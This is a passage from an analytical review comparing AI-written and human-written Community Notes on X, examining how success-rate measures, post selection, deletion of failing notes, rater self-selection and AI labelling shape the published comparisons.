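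A higher average score also doesn't guarantee more notes above the threshold. If a writer replaces its worst notes with mediocre ones, its average rises but X displays no more of its notes. The AI notes show signs of this. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, AI notes had a slightly higher average score than human notes (0.31 compared with 0.29), but the display rates were almost identical.

The AI writer's clearest advantage was in avoiding rejection. Only 1.12% of its notes reached not-helpful status, compared with 4.13% of the human notes. Differences in exposure could also produce a gap like this, because shrinkage can keep a note with few ratings from reaching either helpful or not-helpful status. Under the original cut-off of −0.08, a note with r = −0.10 would score −0.071 with 22 ratings and avoid rejection, but with 51 ratings it would score −0.085 and be rejected.

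Raters still rejected AI notes less often when exposure was more equal. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, they rejected 4 of 680 AI notes and 39 of 858 human notes. Among notes that appeared within an hour of each other, they rejected 2.1% of AI notes and 6.0% of human notes. The common-rater analysis found a difference in the same direction, but its numbers are too small to be conclusive. The automatic filter on the AI drafts may explain part of the difference.

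### Fewer ratings but more success elsewhere

Data from the whole platform complicates the exposure explanation, because AI notes with fewer ratings evidently don't always have a lower display rate. De and colleagues compared AI and human notes from the start of Collaborative Notes in February 2026 to early May. The AI notes again had fewer raters, with a median of 12 compared with 23 for human notes, yet 14.1% of them reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of the human notes.

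The AI success rate is close to the 13.07% in Li and Bakker's study, but the human rate is 9.0% across the platform and 18.02% in their study. All the human notes in their study were on posts that enough users had flagged to bring them to an AI writer, whereas many human notes elsewhere are on posts that few raters will see. These unusually good conditions made the human notes in the study a difficult standard for the AI notes to match.

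De and colleagues did not compare notes written on the same posts, and X's own AI writer favours posts on which a note is likely to succeed. Their figures therefore can't show which kind of writer would do better if both wrote notes on the same posts.

X's writer has also largely overcome the delay that Li and Bakker describe. Miller and colleagues found that by June 2026, when it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, X's writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

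## Why do studies of the same platform report different success rates?

Published success rates for AI notes on X range from about 9% to 89%. Most of the difference comes from which notes the researchers count. In Li and Bakker's data alone, either the human writers or the AI writer can have the higher success rate, depending on whether the count includes notes that never got a verdict. Studies also differ in the posts they cover, in how many weak notes a writer held back or deleted, and in when they took place.

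### One set of notes, several success rates

Of the 1,614 AI notes in Li and Bakker's study, 211 reached helpful status and 18 reached not-helpful status. The 1,332 human notes on the same posts had 240 successes and 55 rejections. The remaining notes, 86% of the AI notes and 78% of the human ones, had no verdict. These counts give four different success rates:

| Measure | Calculation | AI notes | Human notes |
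|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful rate | helpful ÷ all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Hit rate | (helpful − not helpful) ÷ all notes | 12.0% | 13.9% |
| X's version of the hit rate | the same, but without notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Verdict success rate | helpful ÷ (helpful + not helpful) | 92.1% | 81.4% |

The helpful rate is the chance that a submitted note reaches the public. The hit rate also subtracts a point for each rejected note, which lowers the human writers' rate by about four percentage points and the AI writer's by only one.

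X uses its own version of the hit rate to decide how many notes an AI writer may submit. Miller and colleagues explain that this version excludes notes with few ratings so that writers aren't penalized for covering posts that few people see. In Li and Bakker's data, this excludes 30% of the AI notes but only 14% of the human notes, and the AI writer's hit rate becomes slightly higher than that of the human writers, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Under X's rules of June 2026, an AI writer with a hit rate of 12% may submit about 110 notes a day, and one with a rate of 17% may submit about 320.

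The verdict success rate puts the AI writer clearly ahead, because raters rejected so few of its notes.

The success rates change again when posts are counted instead of notes. Humans wrote notes on 814 of the 1,597 posts in the study, and their notes reached helpful status on at most 240 of those posts, or 29%. The AI writer covered all 1,597 and succeeded on at most 211, or 13%. If the 783 posts without human notes count as human failures, the human rate falls to 15%. This would be unfair, since the study includes only posts that the AI writer chose to cover, and people wrote notes on many thousands of others. But a platform that mainly wants to correct more posts would have reason to count posts. Laprevotte cites an earlier finding by De and colleagues that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any.

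### What happens to notes without a verdict

The largest published gap in favour of AI notes comes from R Street Institute, which analysed 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. The study introduced the verdict success rate, and its formula matches its counts:

- For AI notes, 5,673 ÷ (5,673 + 718) = 88.8%.
- For human notes, 35,118 ÷ (35,118 + 16,130) = 68.5%.

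R Street presents the measure as a way to judge quality separately from the shortage of raters. Counting a note that nobody has rated as a failure seems wrong, because the lack of ratings is not evidence about its writer. But leaving out every note without a verdict means assuming that those notes would have done as well as the others if more people had rated them.

A note with a mixed reception can stay without a verdict however many ratings it gets. In Li and Bakker's study, about 70% of the AI notes and 67% of the human notes with at least 50 ratings still had no verdict because they had not won enough support.

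A writer can therefore get a high verdict success rate by writing notes that few people object to and few people strongly support. Suppose one writer submits 100 notes, of which raters approve 10 and reject one. A second writer also submits 100, of which raters approve 30 and reject 10. The first writer's verdict success rate is 91% and the second's is 75%, although the second had three times as many notes shown to the public.

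The measure also leaves out notes that the algorithm blocked because their support came mostly from one political side. These include many of the most important failures, because the central requirement of Community Notes is support from both sides.

R Street then applied each writer's verdict success rate to 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, and projected 6,193 additional helpful notes. That would raise the helpful rate of AI notes from 18.0% to 37.7%.

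R Street's own figures suggest a much smaller gain. They imply that the algorithm had blocked about 15,500 other AI notes for one-sided support. If those count as notes that had enough ratings and failed, the success rate among adequately rated AI notes is:

**5,673 ÷ (5,673 + 718 + 15,500) = 26%**

At that rate, about 1,800 of the 7,040 notes would succeed, and the overall helpful rate would rise to about 24%. Even 24% may be too high, since notes with few ratings may be weaker on average.

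### Which human notes enter the comparison

R Street's AI notes did better than human notes on every measure, including the simple helpful rate (18.0% compared with 8.9%). In Li and Bakker's study, human notes had the higher helpful rate. Both results can be right because R Street counted human notes on any post, while Li and Bakker counted only those on posts their AI writer had covered.

The choice of posts has a very large effect on the hit rate. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, human writers had 10.4% of their notes approved and 9.0% rejected, not counting notes that had few ratings and no verdict. X's formula gives a hit rate of 1.4% for these notes and 16.1% for the human notes in Li and Bakker's study. The periods differ, but the choice of posts is probably the main reason for the gap. The average human writer could submit five notes a day if X applied its quota for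 AI writers to them.

About 17.6% of the human notes in R Street's data classify the post as *not* misleading, an option that AI accounts can't select in X's interface. If none of these notes reached the public, excluding them from the comparison would raise the human helpful rate to 10.9%, still far below the AI rate.

R Street's monthly table adds up to 440,130 human notes, but its summary gives 392,451. With the larger total, the human helpful rate would be 8.0%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the verdict success rates, which depend only on notes with a verdict.

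Finally, R Street downloaded its data on 23 March 2026, when many of that month's notes were still collecting ratings. AI notes from March had a helpful rate of 14.4%, compared with 19.4% in February. Because AI writing was growing quickly, March accounted for a quarter of all AI notes but only about an eighth of human notes. Without March, the AI helpful rate would be about 19%, so the early cut-off slightly understated the AI writers' success.

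### Averages over notes and averages over writers

Li and Bakker's AI writer had a lower helpful rate than the human notes on the same posts, but a higher one than 84.7% of individual human writers, or 78.4% of those who had written at least 30 notes. The second comparison gives every human writer equal weight, and most of those writers wrote about other posts.

Averages over AI notes give most weight to the best AI writers, because X lets successful accounts write more. In R Street's data, the seven busiest AI accounts each wrote more than 2,000 notes and had verdict success rates above 86%. Two accounts did worse than the average human, with rates of 31.6% and 46.2%, but they wrote only 318 notes between them, about 1% of the AI total. The combined rate is therefore a poor predictor of how a newly built AI writer would do.

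X designed its quota to have this effect. A new AI account may submit ten notes a day. After its first 20 notes, its limit depends mainly on its hit rate, with 50 notes a day at 10% and the maximum of 500 at 20%. If raters have rejected eight of an account's last ten notes that received a verdict, its limit drops to two a day.

Lists of top contributors have a different bias. Mantzarlis ranked writers by how many helpful notes they wrote between September and mid-November 2025. An AI account came first, with 174 helpful notes out of 1,143 (15%). Two human writers on the list had 53 each, one out of 102 notes (52%) and the other out of 69 (77%). Some people therefore wrote far more reliably than the leading AI account did at the time. But someone who writes about 100 notes or fewer can appear on such a list only if an unusually large share of them succeed, so these two are not typical of careful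 human writers.

Subject matter also affects the rates. In R Street's data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached helpful status, compared with 22.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment. The researcher Renée DiResta built an AI writer for rumours about the 2026 US midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims of a rigged count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Human and AI writers both proposed notes on these claims, but none were shown to the public, even though California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims. A writer that specialises in such rumours is likely to have a low helpful rate even if its notes are good.

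### How X's Community Writer gets its results

Most AI notes now come from the Community Writer, the system that X runs through several accounts. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while receiving only 22% of the ratings. Its notes reached that status about 1.6 times as often as notes from all other writers, human and AI combined. Those writers needed nearly four times as many ratings for each helpful note.

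Miller and colleagues run both Community Notes and the Community Writer they evaluate, so they have an interest in the result. They have published the writer's code, and say that it gets posts only through the interface open to outside developers and is subject to the same entry requirements and quotas. Outsiders can also check its note counts in X's public data. But the comparison was not designed to isolate the quality of the writing, and the Community Writer's high success rate depends on which posts it covers, which drafts are submitted and which notes are withdrawn.

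#### Choosing among the feeds

The feeds for AI writers come in four sizes. The smallest includes only posts with several explicit requests for a note, while the largest accepts posts with a single informal sign of doubt. Every AI writer can use the smallest feed. To use the next two, a writer must have written at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and a rejection rate of at most 10%. The largest also requires at least 100 more helpful notes than rejected ones in the past 90 days.

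A larger feed offers more opportunities, but a smaller proportion of its posts will ever get a helpful note. Other AI writers take 64% of their notes from the smallest feed and 31% from the next one. The Community Writer covers all four and becomes stricter as the feeds grow:

| Feed | Posts per day | Posts that pass the selection model | Drafts that lead to a submission | Submissions that reach helpful status |
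|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 100% | 28.4% | 10.5% |
| Large | 2,308 | 86.4% | 29.8% | 7.9% |
| XL | 6,489 | 54.4% | 20.2% | 9.6% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 17.1% | 11.7% | 10.5% |

(The counts are of posts. A post counts as a success if at least one of the notes submitted on it succeeded.)

The helpful rate is as high in the largest feed as in the smallest, even though the largest feed's posts are much less promising, because the writer submits a smaller share of its drafts there. The operator can therefore partly control the helpful rate. Stricter limits on submission would probably raise it and produce fewer notes, even if the system wrote no better.

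#### Predicting which posts will succeed

Before writing anything, the Community Writer uses what X calls the Notable Post Model to estimate whether a post will get a helpful note from anyone. The model considers the post's text, the author's history, and engagement figures such as views and reposts. (In the smallest feed, where demand is already clear, it is switched off.)

The model is meant partly to drop posts that too few people will see, since even a good note on them would get too few ratings to succeed. Dropping them raises the success rate and saves raters' time, but leaves some misleading posts uncorrected. Of all the posts on which human writers achieved a helpful note, 73.4% are in the largest feed and 55.8% remain after the model's selection, so the model drops about a quarter of those in the feed.

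#### Filtering the drafts

For each selected post, two models research the claim and write up to three candidate notes each. Other models then predict whether raters will approve. One is specially trained on past ratings. Another compares the draft with the 100 latest helpful notes and 100 recent failures, looking for repeated mistakes. A third checks screenshots of the post and the cited pages. To support a note that the photograph of the flooded airport is several years old, for instance, the cited page must show exactly the same photograph.

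In June, the writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 of them, of which 3,637 were rated helpful. Its success rate was 9.1% per submission but 1.5% per draft. Human writers presumably abandon some drafts too, but nobody records them.

The system also rechecks posts that already have one of its notes, one hour and three hours later, and can submit a revised note if the earlier one hasn't succeeded. Only 5.7% of these revisions reached helpful status, so they lower the system's success rate per note, but they can still raise the number of posts that end up with a helpful note.

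#### Deleting notes that are doing badly

Once a note is on X, the Community Writer checks its ratings every minute. A statistical model estimates the note's chance of success from how many left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters have marked it helpful or not, and which criticisms they chose. The Community Writer deletes the note if success looks unlikely. It normally waits for five ratings, but it can act after three when the model's confidence is very high.

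A hypothetical example shows how much this can change the measures. A writer submits 100 notes. Without any deletions, raters would approve 10, reject 10 and leave 80 without a verdict. Suppose the writer deletes 40 of them early, including nine that were heading for rejection and one that would have succeeded:

| | No deletions | 40 notes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 10 | 9 |
| Not helpful | 10 | 1 |
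| No verdict | 80 | 50 |
| Helpful rate, counting deleted notes | 10% | 9% |
| Helpful rate, ignoring deleted notes | 10% | 15% |
| Hit rate, counting deleted notes | 0% | 8% |
| Verdict success rate | 50% | 90% |

The notes are the same in both columns, and the public sees one fewer helpful note after the deletions. But every measure improves except the helpful rate that counts deleted notes. When X sets quotas, it counts deleted notes in the total but doesn't subtract them as it does rejected ones, so deleting a failing note in time protects an account's quota.

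Miller and colleagues account for this in their own comparison by treating a deleted note as a low-quality result, like a rejected one, and by simulating what would happen if the deletion model were applied to other writers' notes. They also compare helpful rates only among notes that have a verdict, have been deleted, or have at least ten ratings. The Community Writer still has the highest rate, but its lead over other AI writers is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.037), and the comparison does not correct for the different feeds.

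Deletion also helps explain the low share of ratings. Contributors can no longer see or rate a deleted note, while a failing human note may keep collecting ratings for days.

### Success per rating

Raters' time is limited, so both studies also measure how much of it each kind of note uses. R Street divides the total ratings on a group's notes by the number of those notes that reached helpful status, which gives 304 ratings per helpful note for AI and 908 for humans. Miller and colleagues instead calculate the share of ratings that went to notes that became helpful, which is 29% for the Community Writer and 17% for the people X designates "top writers".

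The two measures can disagree because both include ratings that arrive after X has displayed a note. Suppose a human note succeeds with 20 ratings and then attracts 2,000 more because the post goes viral. R Street's measure makes the writer look less efficient, since it counts 2,020 ratings for a single success. Miller and colleagues' measure makes the writer look more efficient, since a larger share of the ratings went to a helpful note. Neither measure shows how many ratings the note needed before X displayed it, which is the number that matters if the goal is to use raters' time well.

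### Posts that an AI writer leaves alone

The measures so far exclude posts for which a writer decided not to write a note. Li and Bakker's AI writer declined to write on about 36% of the posts it retrieved, classifying 29.0% as not needing a note and another 6.9% as having evidence that was too weak. At most about 8.5% of all retrieved posts received a helpful note from this writer.

Li and Bakker checked what happened later on the posts it had skipped:

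| Reason for skipping the post | Later had a human note | Later had a helpful human note | Later had a helpful note from another AI writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note needed | 38.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Not enough evidence | 45.1% | 12.2% | 2.2% |

The 7.8% are fairly clear misjudgments by the standard of Community Notes, since raters from both political sides approved notes on posts that the AI writer thought needed none. The true share could be higher, because some of the remaining 92% may also have deserved a note that nobody wrote or that too few people rated.

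Human contributors often found enough evidence on posts where the AI writer had found too little. They wrote notes on 94% of such posts about sports and 73% of those about AI-generated content, but on only 33% of those about politics and elections. On the first two topics, the system was probably limited more by its research tools than by a real lack of evidence.

A writer that can recognise hard posts can usually raise its success rate by skipping them. Of the posts that the AI writer thought needed no note but that a human took on anyway, about 20% ended up with a helpful human note, compared with up to 29% of the posts that both covered. The AI writer therefore seems to have skipped posts that were harder than average for humans too. Two AI writers with equally good notes could have quite different helpful rates if one attempts more of the difficult posts.

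### Why results age quickly

AI writing on Community Notes has grown so fast that a study can describe a different system from the one in use when it appears. R Street's monthly counts rise from 93 AI notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026. By March, AI accounts were writing 12.7% of all notes. Their share of the notes that the public sees has grown even more:

- In early November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) put the contribution of eight AI accounts at about 10%.
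- According to Indicator, the AI share averaged 11% in December and reached about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026.
- In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote just over half.
- In September, six accounts run by X wrote 55%, as DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports.

The same six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes that month. In May, Indicator described the leading AI accounts as anonymous bots and wrote that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". The public learned only in the autumn that X itself operated the accounts behind most of the published notes. A success rate for "AI notes" in late 2026 therefore largely reflects X's own system, whereas R Street's figures cover 24 accounts whose operators it mostly could not identify. Li and Bakker studied only their own writer and refer readers to Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers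 and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026) for a description of all the AI writers.

The helpful rate of AI notes seems to have fallen as their number grew. R Street's monthly figures were between 17.5% and 20.2% from October 2025 to February 2026, while the Community Writer's rate in June was about 9%. Counting deleted notes, which earlier studies may have left out, may explain part of the fall. Another likely reason is that the Community Writer covers the larger feeds, where fewer posts lead to a helpful note. The number of useful notes on X has risen even as the rate has fallen.

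The results for human notes can change too. Miller and colleagues' figures for June imply a verdict success rate of about 54% for human writers, well below the 68.5% that R Street found for the preceding autumn and winter. AI writers may now reach the easier posts first and leave people with the more contentious ones. The two figures also may not be fully comparable, because Miller and colleagues don't say whether they averaged over notes or writers.

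DiResta argues that X's accounts also have advantages that outsiders can't easily match. X can run its own models and search its own posts without paying for access, while an outside developer has to pay for both. The best evidence about a post is often another post. DiResta's own election bot can't read an official's explanation on X without paid access, and many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so it often has to wait until a journalist publishes the same information elsewhere. DiResta runs a competing AI writer and so isn't neutral either, but the cost of access is easy to verify. DiResta finds that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts, including deleted notes, reach helpful status. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific people.

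### Random assignment

In all these comparisons, writers chose which posts to write notes on, so none can fully separate the effect of a note's quality from the effect of the choice of post. Li and Bakker judged it infeasible to assign posts at random to human and AI writers.

X has already randomised a different part of the process. When both of the Community Writer's models produce a note that passes the filters, the system normally submits only the one from the specially trained model. On a random 10% of posts, it may submit the other model's note as well. Researchers could then compare two notes on the same post, which removes the main problem in comparing success rates across studies. Because the posts are chosen at random, they could also compare the specially trained model's notes on posts with and without the second note, to see how the second note affects ratings. Miller and colleagues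 don't report either comparison.

The same method could test Miller and colleagues' claim that AI notes add to human work instead of replacing it. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had only AI notes. They think people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some of those posts might have received a good human note a few hours later without the AI note. X could check by withholding its AI writer's notes from a random selection of posts and counting how many still get a helpful note from anyone else.

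## Who rates the notes, and what influences their ratings?

Even if X randomly assigned posts to human and AI writers, contributors would still choose which notes to rate and could see which ones came from an AI. The ratings of AI notes therefore depend partly on who chooses to rate them, what those raters have already read, and how they react to the AI label. Li and Bakker's methods account fairly well for differences in who rates the notes, but less well for what raters have already read. The methods can't separate the effect of the label from that of the text, and the label could make AI notes look better or worse than they are.

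### Who turns up

To rate notes, a user needs a verified phone number, an account that has been active for at least six months, and no recent violations of X's rules. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, about 1.3 million people had rated at least one note by December 2025. About 20% of them gave 80% of the 184 million ratings. That averages roughly 570 ratings each, compared with 35 for everyone else.

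Raters also tend to rate notes on the same people's posts repeatedly. In 18.2 million ratings of notes on posts by Democratic and Republican accounts, the paper's fitted curve implies that a rater covers about 340 different post authors in 1,000 ratings. When the researchers shuffled the post authors at random, the figure was about 590. Many of the people who rate a note have therefore rated notes on the same person's posts before.

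Notes on claims that are harder to check also receive fewer ratings. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines that had at least one proposed note. They asked 382 Americans how hard each claim would be to check, with two people judging each post. Contributors had written as many notes on the hard claims as on the easy ones. But the best-supported note received nearly 25 fewer ratings on the hardest claims than on the easiest, and the share of posts with a helpful note was 5.0% for the hardest claims, compared with 9.3% for the easiest.

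Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid the effort of judging difficult claims. They point out that notes on harder claims did not receive more Not Helpful ratings, so negative ratings don't explain why those notes failed. But notes on harder claims also had fewer links and may have been a little weaker. Displaying a note also attracts ratings, so these notes may have received fewer ratings partly because they weren't displayed.

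AI notes got better ratings than human notes on the same posts, so the difficulty of the claim can't explain the gap, but the difficulty of the notes might contribute to it. By a standard formula, Li and Bakker's AI notes required about a tenth-grade American reading level, and the human notes about a seventh-grade level. Reading level had no measurable relationship with the ratings, but that analysis includes only people who rated, so it would miss anyone who found a note hard to read and scrolled past it.

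Li and Bakker adjust for each rater's generosity and political leaning, which probably removes much of the difference between the people who rated AI notes and those who rated human notes. They have no measure of how much a rater knew about the subject or whether the rater already disliked the post's author.

Self-selection can also make the bridging algorithm less accurate. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. When raters mostly chose notes from their own political side, the algorithm held back more of the helpful notes, and more of the notes it published were unhelpful. Both problems eased when raters sought out notes from the other side.

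### What raters have already seen

Some contributors see notes under posts while scrolling, and others use a tab that only contributors can see. The tab, described in Community Notes' 2024 documentation *Needs Your Help ranking*, lists ten posts whose notes need more ratings. X designed it to bring people with different perspectives to each note. X also sends notifications about notes that need help.

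Early ratings affect who sees a note later. X collapses notes with not-helpful status, so a contributor has to click to read one. A note that gets poor early ratings is therefore less likely to improve its status, even if its first few raters were unusual.

A rater who has read one note on a post may judge the next by comparison. If the AI note on the photograph of the flooded airport says only that the airport was dry this morning, it may seem helpful until the rater reads a human note that traces the photograph to another city.

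This learning may not affect AI and human notes equally. On posts with both, most of the human notes came first, so AI notes were more likely than human notes to be added when the post already had another note.

The public data record when a person rated each note but not when they read it, and someone can read both notes before rating either. Using only each person's first rating on a post would reduce the influence of one note on another, but researchers could then no longer compare two ratings by the same person.

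### What the AI label does

The label can change who rates a note as well as what they think of it. In a hypothetical example, 100 contributors see a note. Without a label, 70 of them would mark it Helpful and 30 Not Helpful. Twenty of the 100 dislike AI, and those 20 would have split evenly between the two ratings. The result with a label depends on what they do:

| Response of the 20 people who dislike AI | Helpful | Not Helpful | Share of Helpful ratings |
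|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore the label | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| They skip the note | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| They mark the note Not Helpful | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Contributors' attitudes to AI can change an AI-written note's ratings even when its text stays the same. Contributors hostile to AI make the note look better if they don't rate it, and worse if they vote against it. Those who trust an AI more than an anonymous volunteer could have the opposite effects.

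In Li and Bakker's study, every AI note carried the label and no human note did. Comparing the same person's ratings of AI and human notes removes differences in who rated each kind, but it doesn't remove any bias from people who mark down AI notes on principle. Li and Bakker's statistical model doesn't remove it either, because it gives each rater a single level of generosity for all notes and so can't represent someone who rates human notes more generously than AI notes.

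On posts with both AI and human notes, raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful tagged, on average, 48.3% of AI notes and 45.5% of human notes as using unbiased language. The AI notes may have been more neutral, or some raters may have chosen the tag because they expected a machine to be neutral.

If the label lowers ratings overall, the text of the AI notes is better than their measured advantage suggests. If it raises them, the text is worse. The evidence doesn't establish which is true, but it gives some reason to doubt that the label has a very large effect:

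- Contributors don't seem to avoid AI notes in large numbers, since AI notes collected about as many ratings as human notes that appeared at about the same time.
- In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a randomly assigned AI label made no significant difference to people's trust in a correction. But these were recruited members of the public, and contributors to Community Notes may have stronger opinions about AI.

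An average effect near zero could also hide a difference between political groups. Li and Bakker's AI notes had almost no advantage among right-leaning raters once the model adjusted for generosity. Those raters may have objected to the label, to the mainstream news outlets the notes often cited, or to the corrections themselves. Researchers can't tell these reasons apart without a test that varies the label separately from the text.

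X labels all AI notes, so a forecast of how such notes will do on X should include the label's effect. That effect is a problem, however, when someone uses the ratings to claim that an AI writes better corrections than people do.

### Collaborative Notes

Grok drafts a Collaborative Note after a contributor with a strong writing record flags a post, and contributors can then respond to the draft in writing. De and colleagues analysed 211,850 pieces of feedback on the 19,146 versions of these notes written by early May 2026.

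Most of the feedback was ratings alone, but it included 10,458 written suggestions. About 40% of the suggestions disputed a claim, 21% concerned whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources but only 1.2% of the suggestions that expressed a moral or personal opinion.

Another 4.8% of the suggestions, about 500, objected to the use of AI in Community Notes. This percentage is not an estimate of how many contributors oppose it, because those who do may refuse to help improve AI drafts, or may mark a draft Not Helpful without writing a suggestion. The objections do show that at least some people rate these notes partly on who wrote them.

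On average, raters of Collaborative Notes had given 936 ratings, compared with 252 for raters of other notes. Among the Collaborative Notes raters, 83.3% had earned the right to write notes themselves. They were also more politically polarised than the other raters, with more of them in two separate camps and fewer in between.

Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reach helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes that an AI wrote alone and 9.0% of human notes. De and colleagues don't specify whether the 1.8% refers to versions or to complete notes. If it refers to versions, about 345 versions reached helpful status, on at most 3.3% of the posts. The rate is low either way, but it is a poor measure of whether people and AI write good notes together.

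One reason is that few people rate Collaborative Notes. The median Collaborative Note had five raters, even when De and colleagues counted everyone who had rated any of its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Under the scoring formula given earlier, a note with five ratings would need an average remainder of 1.12 to reach the threshold. That is more than the full difference between Not Helpful and Helpful, so at least half of the Collaborative Notes had practically no chance of reaching it under the main model.

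The shortage probably isn't the whole explanation, because even if all the successful notes came from the better-rated half, the success rate in that half would be only about 3.6%. De and colleagues suggest that some contributors avoid these notes because they dislike working with AI or feel they have to write a suggestion.

Revision makes the shortage worse, because each new version starts with no ratings. Among posts with at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who had rated the first version came back to rate the second, and by the fifth version the figure was 21.7%. A change in score between versions may therefore reflect different raters as well as different text.

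The posts are different too. About three quarters of the posts with a Collaborative Note (76.5%) had no other note. These posts may have been harder to correct or just less prominent, and De and colleagues leave the question open. Difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 14.1% and 1.8%, because among the vaccine posts that Wack and colleagues studied, the success rate on the hardest claims was more than half the rate on the easiest. But X's own AI writer picks posts on which it predicts its notes will succeed, which raises the rate for AI notes.

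De and colleagues found that the final version of a Collaborative Note, revised after human feedback, scored higher on average than the first, and that the improvement was larger for notes with more revisions. They interpret this as evidence that the feedback works. Part of the improvement could be due to chance, because X replaces a version more readily if it has received a not-helpful verdict. Some of those versions will have happened to get harsh raters at first, and their replacements would tend to score higher even with the same text.

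A closer analysis covered 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had scores. Larger improvements followed suggestions that disputed a claim or came from very active raters, while smaller ones followed suggestions from people at either political extreme. These are useful clues about which feedback helps, but they come from only about 3% of all revisions. Comparing ratings from people who rated both versions would be a fairer test of the method than its success rate.

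### Very active and organised raters

A small group of people can affect which notes the public sees without breaking any rules. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* tested this by removing the most active raters from the data and rerunning X's published code. Without the top ten, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3.0%) lost their helpful status. The researchers then removed the top 10,000, about 0.8% of all raters. Of the notes that had not-helpful status either before or after this removal, only 69% had it both times.

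These raters are also more polarised than others, which makes their influence more worrying. But the researchers didn't remove the same number of ratings from ordinary raters for comparison. A note just above the threshold can fail after losing one or two favourable ratings, whoever gave them. So the experiment shows that the results depend on a small number of people, but not that their ratings have an unusually large effect.

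It also doesn't distinguish between AI and human notes. Very active raters would bias the comparison only if they treated the two differently. The suggestions on Collaborative Notes give some reason to suspect that a few do, and researchers could check this using the public data.

Organised groups could do more damage. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, 5–20% of raters could keep helpful notes they targeted from being published. On X, 5% of all raters would be about 65,000 people, but a campaign against a single note would need far fewer. Laprevotte simulated such campaigns against a reconstruction of X's main scoring model. One hostile rating from an established account was enough to remove a published note in 24.4% of cases, and five were enough in 66.4%. Five friendly accounts could get a pending note published only 4.0% of the time.

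The reconstruction leaves out X's other scoring models and many of its safeguards, so these percentages probably overstate the risk on the live platform. X has also strengthened its defences since some of this research. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a joint study by Stanford University and the Community Notes team, tested coordinated attacks in simulation, and X added countermeasures before the study was published.

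Columbia Journalism Review found appeals on Telegram that tried to organise votes. Li and Bakker's results show no obvious sign of a campaign against AI notes, since raters rejected fewer AI notes than human notes. A campaign could still have gone unnoticed, because it only has to keep a note below the display threshold, not get it rejected.

### Raters chosen at random

Most people rate a note because its post appeared in their feed, so they may already have an opinion on the subject or the author. To partly correct for this self-selection, X occasionally shows users notes at random and marks the resulting ratings as "population-sampled" in the public data.

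Laprevotte used these ratings to test a new rule for publishing notes. The rule compares a note with notes X has already published, using eight measures of how much support and opposition it has from each political side. A note qualifies for publication if its evidence is at least as strong on every measure as that of five earlier notes and it passes some further safeguards. Laprevotte kept the population-sampled ratings out of the rule to use them as a separate check.

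Among 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, the rule published 35,945 that X had not. These are the shares of Helpful ratings from population-sampled raters, leaving out Somewhat Helpful:

| Notes | Share of Helpful ratings |
|---|---|
| Published only by the new rule | 85.8% |
| Published only by X | 86.5% |
| Published by both | 92.0% |
| All notes published by X | 90.8% |

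Notes published only under the new rule did about as well as those published only by X, though not as well as X's published notes overall. This supports the view that many unpublished notes would satisfy people who did not seek them out, and makes it less likely that only enthusiasts for the subject supported those notes.

With random selection, people don't choose which note they are asked to rate, but they can still ignore it, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Laprevotte's description also doesn't specify whether every contributor and every note has the same chance of selection. And since raters have joined Community Notes, their ratings don't necessarily represent the opinions of X's users in general.

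Another weakness is that few notes have enough of these ratings. Laprevotte required at least three per note, which can distort comparisons. One test compared the new rule with a looser version of the Gaussian scorer, the second model that X uses to publish notes. Overall, 91.0% of ratings on the notes added by the new rule were Helpful, compared with 87.5% for those added by the Gaussian scorer. But both methods had added many of those notes. Among the notes that only one method added, the Gaussian scorer's did better by 2.1 percentage points.

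The overall result was misleading because the random ratings covered the two sets unevenly. Only 5.5% of the notes that the new rule alone added had grades from random ratings, compared with 28.8% of those that only the Gaussian scorer added. The notes that both added did well, and they therefore made up 77% of the graded notes for the new rule but only 39% for the Gaussian scorer.

X's own scoring system also uses population-sampled ratings. Some of X's published notes may have qualified partly because these raters liked them, so the same ratings aren't a fully independent test of X's choices. This gives X's notes an advantage over notes published only under the new rule.

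Laprevotte doesn't report results for AI notes and human notes separately. Outsiders could separate them, since the public data show which writers are AI and which ratings came from population sampling. If the population-sampled raters also rated AI notes higher than human notes on the same posts, self-selection would be a much less likely explanation for Li and Bakker's result. But if the raters could see the AI label, the comparison still wouldn't separate the label's effect from the text's.

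## Does a helpful rating mean that a note is accurate?

Most notes with helpful status are probably accurate, but many accurate notes never reach it, especially notes about elections. The accuracy of AI notes is less certain, because Li and Bakker, like X's own team, judged them by raters' responses and did not check the facts independently.

### Acceptance and accuracy

Using ratings to measure accuracy raises a problem of construct validity, because ratings measure approval across viewpoints. Raters from both sides may accept a false note or fail to agree on a true one.

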